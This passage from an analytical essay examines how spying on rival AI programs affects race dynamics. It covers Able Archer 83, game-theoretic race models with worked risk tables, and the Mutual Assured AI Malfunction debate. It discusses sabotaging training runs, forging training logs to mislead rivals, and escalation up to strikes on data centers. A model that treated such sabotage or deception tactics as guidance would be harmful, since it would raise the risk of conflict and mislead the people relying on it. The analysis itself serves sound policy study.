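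The two sides also disagree about the Soviet alert. Miles says it ended on November 9, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, and argues that frightened commanders would hardly have relaxed then. The Board says only that the alert was over by November 11, and its dates for the halt in flights imply that some precautions continued until November 10. An article in War on the Rocks argues that an alert during a large NATO exercise does not prove that war was close, and that Perroots's evidence does not show that aircraft carried live nuclear weapons. But the Board also reports that nuclear weapons left storage, which is harder to dismiss as routine.

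The records are incomplete on both sides. Historians still cannot use the KGB's archives freely, and what East German officers wrote does not prove what Andropov thought in his hospital bed. Former Soviet officials who said decades later that nobody was afraid may have wanted to look calm. The State Department has also made the American record less complete by removing 15 pages on Able Archer from its official history, according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*.

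On the available evidence, Soviet commanders took unusual precautions, and at least some were probably worried. There is no good evidence that the Politburo considered striking first. RYAN seems to have sustained an existing fear but to have lacked the authority to start a war on its own.

### Which of the two do training metrics resemble?

In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who think China will win if the United States slows down misjudge what China can do. The comparison with the missile gap is fair in one respect. The Air Force forecast that the Soviets would build as many missiles as their factories could produce, and an analyst makes the same mistake by assuming that a rival will use every chip at a site for one training run.

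The Foreign Policy article suggests that Washington may be watching the wrong thing, because it judges the race by the technical quality of models while Beijing cares more about how widely people and companies use them. A Chinese plan from August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, although Minval notes that it is unclear what the percentage measures. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined. If wide use matters most, the United States could read every training log in China correctly and still misjudge the competition. A specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says an army's three-month lead in models can disappear if its rival is better at putting them to use.

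Large data centers are the evidence of a rival's AI projects that most resembles missile launchers, because satellites can photograph them. They are less conclusive than launchers because chips, unlike missiles, have many uses, and because smaller sites are easier to hide. Still, photographs that show no new giant data center are evidence that the rival is not about to begin a training run that needs one.

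Training metrics are as exact as a count of missiles but harder to interpret. A loss of 1.94 means little without the tokenizer and the test text, just as a score of 45 meant little without the KGB's 40,000 weights. A test score is easier to interpret, but only if the analyst knows which test it was and can trust the log. Governments may also be tempted to combine chips, researchers and test scores into one index of AI strength, with a danger threshold. The index's designers would have to choose the weights, and a country's score could fall toward the threshold because a rival was growing faster, even while the country's own AI kept improving.

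A training log can also show that a rival is close to a powerful model more easily than it can show that the rival is far from one. Even if the logged run is going slowly, the rival may have another run that nobody has found. In 1961 analysts could search the railways for launch sites, but no spy can search every computer in a country for a second run. Stolen logs are therefore more likely to confirm the fears of a government that already expects the worst than to relieve them.

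The signs around a secret project are much more like the KGB's list. Researchers may stop publishing or travelling abroad, and a company may suddenly buy more chips or offer its customers less computing power. These changes could mean that a breakthrough is near, or just that the company fears spies, has new legal advice, or underestimated demand for its products. Such signs sometimes do point to a secret project, as the sudden lack of Western papers on fission did in 1942. But to judge them, an agency has to know how often they appear when nothing unusual is happening, and few people keep records of that.

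The wording of an agency's request also affects what its officers report. Officers asked to count the chips at a site can report a high or low number, but those asked to find signs of a secret project can report only success or failure, and their superiors may treat failure as laziness. Moscow's most useful source in 1983 was probably Rupp, who worked inside NATO's headquarters and could report that nothing was happening. The nearest equivalent in an AI laboratory would be someone who knows its whole schedule of training runs.

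## Models of races in which rivals learn each other's progress

Economists and political scientists use simple games to study how intelligence affects arms races, since nobody can rerun a real one, such as the race for the atomic bomb, to see whether better intelligence would have made it safer. They change what the rivals know about each other and calculate the outcome. More knowledge makes a disaster more likely in some of these games, but in others it helps the rivals stop in time or keeps one from attacking the other by mistake.

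### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses its level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

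A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions, in three cases. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of 0% when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's.

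Public knowledge is dangerous here because the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead, it chooses s = 0.3, since with any more, a rival that dropped all its precautions would overtake it. The risk is then 70%. A team that knows only its own capability can't tell when a rival is close, so it doesn't cut its precautions in response. In this example it sets its precautions at half its capability, so the strong teams, which usually win, are fairly careful.

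The result depends on enmity. If e and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when everything is public. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams don't know even their own capability, but that is hard to imagine at a modern AI company, which constantly tests its own models. Spying moves a race from private knowledge toward public knowledge, so the relevant comparison is between those two cases.

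### How much a small lead is worth

The highest score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add some. Two states have capabilities x₁ and x₂ and choose precautions s₁ and s₂, and each state's performance is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

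Here e is the constant, about 2.718, and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 2, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 55% of the time, and at m = 10 it wins 73% of the time. As m grows very large, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

Enmity is now η, and the payoffs are otherwise the same. State 1 can expect

u₁ = s₁P + (1 − η)s₂(1 − P)

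The first term is its own safe victory and the second is its rival's, which it values less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when this knowledge is private, unless decisiveness (m) is high. With η = 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer when m rises above 6.

When rivals know each other's capabilities, a leader who is far ahead can relax, but rivals who are close both cut precautions to get ahead. They cut heavily in a decisive race, because even a tiny advantage settles the outcome. As decisiveness falls, close rivals gain less from each cut and quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability restore precautions more slowly. A weak state still suspects that it is behind and keeps taking risks that it might give up if it knew how far behind it was.

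Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how certain competitors are about what it takes to win. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work and about how long it would take. The United States spent heavily and went ahead with its first test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

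People who expect AI to speed up its own development, so that a lead of a few months keeps growing, in effect believe that m is high, and they should worry about what happens when a stolen log reveals a close race. Believing that wide use of AI matters more than having the best model implies a low m, and people who hold this view should be more willing to let rivals see each other's progress.

### A worked example

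The effect of a misreading is easiest to calculate at the highest enmity, η = 1. A state then cares only about winning safely, so its payoff is s₁P. It adds precautions until the extra safety is worth no more than the lost chance of winning:

P − s₁ × m × P(1 − P) = 0

s₁ = 1 / (m(1 − P))

Since 1 − P is the rival's chance of winning, a state takes more precautions, up to the maximum of 1, when its rival is less likely to win.

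Let m be 10. If the rivals know they are level, each has a 50% chance of winning, so each sets s = 1/(10 × 0.5) = 0.2. The winner then causes a disaster 80% of the time.

Now suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning. It sets s = 1/(10 × 0.2) = 0.5, and the laggard sets s = 1/(10 × 0.8) = 0.125. The gap in capability that produces those odds is

0.5 − 0.125 + ln(0.8/0.2)/10 ≈ 0.51

and the risk is

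1 − (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.125) = 0.575

or 57.5%. The same steps for a leader with a 90% chance give a gap of 1.11 and a risk of 8.9%.

A state that misjudges the gap chooses precautions to suit the gap it believes exists. In the table, each state is assumed to think that its rival sees the race the same way it does.

| True gap | What the rivals believe | Leader's precautions | Laggard's precautions | Disaster risk |
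|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The truth | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.51 | The truth | 0.50 | 0.125 | 57.5% |
| 1.11 | The truth | 1.00 | 0.11 | 8.9% |
| 1.11 | Both think they are level | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 1.11 | Only the leader thinks they are level | 0.20 | 0.11 | 80% |
| 1.11 | Only the laggard thinks they are level | 1.00 | 0.20 | 3.5% |
| 0 | Both think the same state leads by 1.11 | 1.00 (supposed leader) | 0.11 (supposed laggard) | 89% |

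In the model, a race is as dangerous when the leader wrongly believes it is close as when it really is close. The United States made that mistake about the German atomic bomb. If American AI companies are well ahead but the US government believes that China has caught up, the whole increase in risk comes from that belief, whatever the Chinese government thinks. The laggard's mistake does no harm in the model. A laggard that knows it is far behind has little to lose and takes almost no precautions, so one that wrongly thinks it is level is slightly more careful.

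It is also dangerous for two level states to believe that one of them is ahead. The one that thinks it is behind takes risks, and because its rival is taking full precautions and is not actually ahead, it wins almost every time. But if each state thinks it is ahead by 1.11, both take full precautions and the risk is zero.

These percentages are not forecasts, since halving the enmity lowers the risk in a level race from 80% to 60%, and nobody knows the true value of η either. But they do account for officials who expect the worst, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out. In their private case, a state doesn't know its rival's capability but accurately knows the range it could fall in, which such officials do not. All three of their cases also give both states the same kind of knowledge, whereas a successful spy informs only one.

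The paper uses the missile gap as its historical example of a race in which private knowledge did harm, and the Space Race as one in which public knowledge did, because the first American satellite followed Sputnik by only four months. South Africa's secret nuclear program, by contrast, prompted no race with its rivals. These examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they can't test it. The missile gap was also a false belief that the Air Force had convinced itself of, with Khrushchev's help, which is closer to the errors in the table than to simple ignorance.

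### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

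The main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance, failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their scores on a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The researchers also looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds of an Unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

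The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates instead link a lead to a slightly higher chance of choosing Unsafe again.

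If governments behave like these players, news that a rival is skipping safety tests could do more damage than news of its rank in the race. A spy would be more likely to find evidence of skipped tests in staff messages than in a loss curve. But every player could see the rival's moves, so the experiment didn't test whether hiding them would have made people more careful. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, while disasters in the race models hurt everyone.

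### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which the important question is whether a rival has stopped. It introduces the model with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

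In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms improve their technology at a steady pace until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and the risk depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also fit the United States and China.

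At first, going further is worth the risk whatever the rival does. After a certain point, each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too. A firm is past that point if, for example, another month of work would raise its future profits by 2% but carries a 3% chance of disaster.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If the news travels slowly, stopping first means falling behind for a long time, and both firms may continue until disaster is certain. If the news is fast enough, both firms always stop eventually. Under an extra condition on profits, the average distance they go past that point then has an upper limit proportional to the average delay in the news.

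Faster detection can also do harm when each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If the firms trust each other very little, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Somewhat faster detection can then rule out the immediate stop, because each firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first. An immediate stop becomes possible again only if detection is very fast.

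A spy can tell whether a rival is still training more reliably than who is ahead, because a training log is better evidence of whether a run is continuing than of how good the resulting AI will be. But a real developer, unlike the firms in the theoretical model, can move the run to another site or restart it the next morning, so the spy would have to keep watching even after reporting that a rival had stopped.

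### When a state can attack

The rivals in these models can cut corners but can't bomb or sabotage each other. Political scientists have studied such attacks mainly with nuclear weapons in mind. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if a state's military investments are perfectly visible, peace prevails, because the state knows a rival would attack before the investment paid off. If the state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

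*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) includes a model, built with Muhammet Bas, of how suspicion grows over time. State B must complete two stages to get a nuclear weapon. In each period it has a probability ε of completing the first stage and, after that, a probability λ of completing the second. State A sometimes learns which stage B has reached and sometimes learns nothing. If the weapon would shift power enough to make war worthwhile, A attacks when it discovers that B is in the second stage. A may also attack when it has learned nothing for so long that it thinks B has probably reached the second stage.

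If ε is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, A should put the chance that B has reached the second stage at 28% after one period without news, 60% after three and 77% after five. A single reliable report that B is still in the first stage returns that chance to zero. Coe suggests this pattern might fit Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war over suspected weapons programs until inspectors revealed how rudimentary they were.

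If A attacks on suspicion alone, the war may be a mistake, because A may be right that B wants the weapon but wrong about how close B is to getting it.

Suspicion grows much less if the second stage is the quicker one. With ε at 0.1 and λ at 0.3, A's estimate of the chance that B has passed the first stage never rises above 26%, because a B that had passed it would probably have finished by now and tested its weapon publicly. AI has no equivalent test that a developer must hold in the open. If B could finish in secret, the chance that it had passed the first stage would be 65% after ten periods, with the same ε and λ.

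Better intelligence makes mistaken wars much rarer in this model, but it has other effects that depend on how good A's intelligence is to begin with. If it is poor, a small improvement can lead A to wait longer for news, which gives B more time to finish. If it is fairly good, further improvement makes A more likely to catch B in the second stage and attack, so wars become more common overall. In the published version, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe warn that better monitoring may therefore encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. They also report that the progress of nuclear programs, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most of the historical confrontations turned out.

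Monitoring can also make an agreement possible. B gives up its program in return for concessions, and A threatens war if B cheats. If B is already in the second stage, its temptation is the shift in power that a weapon would bring, multiplied by the chance of getting one. That has to be no greater than the penalty A can threaten, multiplied by the chance that A finds out:

λ × (shift in power) ≤ (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × (cost of war)

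Here τ is the chance that A detects the work in a given period, and the cost of war is the sum of both states' costs. If λ is 0.1, the weapon would shift 30% of what the two states dispute, and a war would cost them a combined 5% of it, then the agreement holds only if τ is at least 56%. A must also prefer war to letting B finish, since otherwise its threat of war is not credible.

### How bad intelligence invites attacks

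In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) model a state that can respond to the quality of its enemy's spying. The state decides whether to build a bomb. It can prove that it has none by opening its facilities, but some governments find this too humiliating or dangerous. The enemy's intelligence system correctly reports whether the state has a bomb with probability α, and both states know α.

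In their example, α is 80%, so the spies miss one bomb in five. Partly for this reason, a target that refuses inspection builds a bomb 82% of the time. An all-clear therefore still leaves a 53% chance that there is a bomb. The enemy always attacks after an alarm and attacks 37.5% of the time after an all-clear, whether or not the all-clear is correct. Altogether, it attacks half of the targets that refuse inspection but have built nothing.

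With the same payoffs and spying that is 95% accurate, the target builds a bomb only about 6% of the time. The enemy never attacks when its spies report no bomb, and it attacks only 4.5% of the targets that don't have one. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a state could gain by leaking information to its enemy's spies.

Small improvements in accuracy may not help, however. Going from 60% to 80% raises the probability that the target builds a bomb from 63% to 82%. The enemy was already attacking after every alarm, so better detection can't make it more likely to attack after one. But it trusts an all-clear more, which protects a bomb that the spies have missed. Better intelligence starts to discourage building only above about 86% accuracy.

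Nobody knows how accurately a rival could detect a bid for overwhelming AI power from a stolen training log. Attempts to forecast a model's abilities from an unfinished run have a poor record, which suggests that the accuracy could well be below that kind of threshold. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter such bids by threatening sabotage, would depend on similar signals.

### Where the assumptions fail

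Most of these models have two players, each acting as a single unit, whereas the AI race has several competing companies in each country. Armstrong and colleagues allow for more teams, and the effect is large. With five teams instead of two, and the other values from the first example unchanged, the risk is 60% when no team knows anything and 67% in both of the other cases. What the teams know about each other hardly matters, because another team is nearly always close behind the leader.

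The race models also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. The extension seems realistic for AI, since a company that comes second still releases its model. When the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. In the level race above, both would cut their precautions from 0.2 to 0.1, and the risk would rise from 80% to 90%.

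These race models assume that a state can't become more capable in response to what it learns. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to raise its military budget greatly. But the AI race has already lasted years, and a government that learns it is behind can buy more chips or bring its laboratories together, much as the United States gave its own satellite program more priority after Sputnik. If the laggard in the worked example learned the true gap and narrowed it from 1.11 to 0.51, the risk would rise from 8.9% to 57.5%, so news of a large gap would be reassuring only until the laggard responded.

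The models with intelligence signals assume that signals can be wrong but not forged. In the worked example, however, a state would have a strong reason to forge its logs. Suppose two rivals are level, and one forges its logs to look 1.11 behind. If the other believes the logs, it takes full precautions. The forger can then take precautions of about 0.8 and still win 88% of the time, which raises its chance of a safe victory from 10% to 70%. The overall risk of disaster also falls, from 80% to 17%. But a rival that understood this incentive would not believe a log that showed weakness, so a state that really was far behind would have no easy way to prove it.

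Real spies may also steal methods, which none of these models includes. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage to future research. In the worked example, two states that wrongly think they are level face a risk of 80%. If spying only revealed the true gap of 1.11, the risk would fall to 8.9%. If the laggard's spies also copied enough methods to halve the gap, the risk would fall only to about 55%. If they copied enough to close the gap, the risk would stay at 80%.

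*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which studies when states deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a laggard's catching up lowers the shared risk when the rivals are bitter and their capabilities are already fairly close. A laggard in that position is willing to gamble on an unsafe technology while it is behind. When the rivals are less hostile or the laggard is much weaker, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so catching up raises the risk.

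Copying only a rival's training metrics would come close to revealing capabilities without changing them. But an intruder who could read those metrics for months would probably also find messages in which engineers explain their methods, and would have little reason not to copy those too.

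## The proposal to deter AI dominance by spying and sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if either the United States or China came too close to winning the AI race, the other would sabotage its efforts. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and proposed ways to make it stable. The threat of sabotage can work only if each government knows roughly how far the other's laboratories have progressed, which is why much of the debate about MAIM concerns how much spies can learn.

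### Why states would sabotage each other

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use such an AI only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. If the developer lost control of the AI, every country would be in danger.

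*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the danger will come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming, and a rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to stop it.

A state could escalate against a rival's AI project in steps, giving the rival chances to back down. It would spy first, then try covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and then openly attack data centers with cyber weapons or bombs. As a last step, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds harsher possibilities, including assassinating researchers and setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States.

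The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAIM, however, a state strikes before its rival achieves AI dominance, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought governments could make deterrence by sabotage less dangerous by planning for it instead of improvising in a crisis. Each government would say in advance which projects it would not tolerate and how it would respond. Governments would also build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that the defenses looked like a drastic escalation. Over time, agreed inspections could supplement spying.

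Every step requires information about the rival. A government has to know that a recursion has begun, or is about to, before it can threaten anyone. It has to distinguish the data center doing the research from those serving customers. After a covert attack, it has to find out whether the run has slowed before deciding whether to go further. Satellites can find the buildings, but most of the other evidence would be in training metrics, plans and staff messages.

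This puts MAIM at odds with ordinary security advice. Delaney points out that people who prefer MAIM to an American push for superintelligence should not want American laboratories to reach RAND's fifth and highest security level. If Chinese spies can still see a project and Chinese hackers can still disrupt it, Beijing has less reason to use missiles. But weak security would also let China steal the model.

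### What spies might miss

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the two governments can watch each other well enough. He expects them to judge each other's progress too much by chips and data centers, when a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data can matter just as much. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead, and activate plans for sabotage, when China was preparing a nationwide cloud service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design.

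His real example is DeepSeek's R1, which senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said had surprised them. But they could have anticipated it from DeepSeek's published figures, without any spying.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but answer that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM. They are largely right that the fear would exist anyway, since governments would still spy and worry. Their answer is weaker on how governments would respond, because a government that has promised and prepared to sabotage dangerous projects can act faster on a false alarm and loses more credibility if it ignores a real one.

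Arnold also worries that a laboratory could make a breakthrough before its rival understood what was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. Even months might not be enough. Suppose spies need two months to discover a recursion, officials need one to agree on what they are seeing, and saboteurs need two to get into position. They would have a month to spare if the recursion took six months, but would be too late if it took four. Saboteurs could save time by preparing in advance, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect military hackers to do, but that means hiding in a rival's systems in peacetime. If the rival found them, it might think an attack had begun.

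The work may also be spread across many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models. Leading Chinese companies publish more of their models, but he thinks foreign spies would find these companies harder to infiltrate, partly because the Chinese state can watch people and organizations more freely. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most laboratories have lax security. Finding the data centers narrows the search but does not show which company is about to automate its research, and the laboratories are trying to improve their security.

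Arnold's remaining objection is that a spy who can see how close a rival is can often steal what would help the spy's own country get there first. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, saw this as an advantage. The commenter wrote that stealing weights is arguably a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap that makes a rival dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Theft could therefore make war less likely by keeping the laggard in the race, though the country that paid for the model would probably object.

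MAIM also gives a leading state a reason to understate its progress. Arnold expects states to do this by spreading false information, since rivals wouldn't bother to sabotage a project that seemed to be failing. A forged training log would work well for this.

### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no moment as hard to mistake as a nuclear missile launch, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one to seem worth a war. If AI does 80% of a laboratory's research one month and 85% the next, a rival would struggle to say that the laboratory had crossed a line. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of a self-reinforcing process may already be visible, because AI engineering now depends so heavily on AI coding agents.

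Hendrycks and Khoja say that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on its own would clearly justify sabotage. They add that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney says that uncertainty also restrains Russia when it flies aircraft near NATO countries, since nobody has specified exactly what would get a jet shot down. But radar can show both sides where the jet is, so they only have to argue about how serious its flight was. With an unreleased AI model, they might not even agree that anything had happened.

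In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay in a series that gives authors' own views.

| Condition | Abecassis's doubts about MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival must cross the line to do the forbidden thing | Automated research may be so close to dominance that the line comes too late |
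| Others can monitor the line | Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do |
| States can communicate the line clearly | AI improves broadly, so a better programming model is also a better AI researcher |
| The threatening state is able to act | Sabotage would probably only delay a project |
| It is willing to act | Open attacks could lead to a wider war |
| The cost outweighs the gain | A delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
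| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead it to gamble |

The plan for monitoring is also circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to help states demand inspections. But a state needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening other targets, such as harmless AI projects, until its rival lets inspectors in. He notes that states have reason to resist such blackmail.

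He would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in data centers for frontier training. Satellites could help check that, and nobody would have to interpret a stolen loss curve. An earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, so the two positions are fairly close on this point.

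### When the alarm is probably false

A government that thinks its rival may be close to a breakthrough can wait for better information and risk acting too late, or attack and risk starting a war over a false alarm. Arnold fears that each side, expecting the other to attack, would feel pressure to attack first. Even without that pressure, a government that reasons carefully could attack in response to an alarm it believes is probably false. The following figures are invented.

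Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough at 5%. They watch for an indicator, perhaps a jump in test scores, that appears in 90% of cases when a rival is close and 10% of cases when it is not. If it appears, the chance becomes

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

or 32%. About two in three of these alarms are false.

Suppose a strike would certainly stop the rival but would itself cause a loss 30% as large as the one the government fears from the breakthrough. If the feared loss is 100, the government loses an average of 32 by doing nothing and 30 by striking, so it strikes.

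Waiting for a second, independent indicator of the same quality changes the result. If it appears, the chance that the rival is close rises to 81%. If it does not, the chance falls back to 5%, where it began, and the government can stand down. After the first alarm, there is a 36% chance that the second indicator will appear and lead to a strike, and a 3.2% chance that the rival is close but the indicator misses it. The average cost is then

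0.36 × 30 + 0.032 × 100 ≈ 14

which is less than half the cost of striking at once. Over 1,000 assessments like this, a government that struck after one alarm would wrongly attack 95 times. If it required two, it would wrongly attack nine or ten times, though it would also miss nine or ten real threats instead of five.

The rival might finish while the government waits for the second indicator. In this example, waiting is still better unless a rival that is close has more than about a 79% chance of finishing before that indicator arrives. Few governments would estimate the chance to be that high unless they expected a recursion to take only days.

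The second signal helps much less if it isn't independent of the first. A large purchase of chips and a rise in electricity use could both come from Arnold's cloud service. If a false alarm from the first signal is accompanied by one from the second half the time, two alarms raise the chance that the alarms are real only to 46%, but analysts who assume the signals are independent will still report 81%. Similarly, agreement between two agencies adds no evidence if both have read the same forged log.

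Doubts about whether sabotage would work also weaken the case for acting on one alarm. At 32%, a strike is worthwhile only if it has at least a 93% chance of working. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. AI developers can also resume an attacked training run from an earlier checkpoint. A government that accepts these limits has less reason to strike on a false alarm, though its threats will frighten its rival less.

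The longer an agency monitors a rival, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If it gets an independent reading every month, it has a 72% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year about a rival that is nowhere near a breakthrough.

### Would a nuclear power attack?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND thought MAIM would be hard to believe, and dangerous if believed. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. If both governments still adopted the policy, the result would be what the three called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which they watched each other so anxiously that a misreading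 could lead to an attack.

They also doubted that the threat would change a rival's plans. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that carried on would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose a safer method of development if a recursion attracted the most sabotage. They add that if it protected its sites and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

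AI laboratories need protection from criminals and ordinary spies, and RAND has urged them to improve their security. Under MAIM, however, a rival could mistake a routine security upgrade for the start of a bid for dominance.

The two sides also disagree about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of small steps, with faster progress in some fields than others and many benefits taking years to appear. If he is right, a government that misjudges its rival's progress by a few months can recover. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if AI begins to improve itself recursively, falling a few months behind could become a permanent disadvantage.

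Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States spread out, conceal and protect its own projects so that an attack would not be worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to an all-out race. Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as it can about Chinese AI. If both governments followed his advice, each would be trying to learn about projects that the other was concealing.

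In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues gave further reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's program. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. Data centers have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither of those countries has nuclear weapons.

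Rendall and colleagues do not rule out such a war. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might enter a war expecting to win. One restraint they describe is that some officials think superintelligence is science fiction. Successful spying could remove that restraint, because those officials might reconsider after reading a rival's internal test scores.

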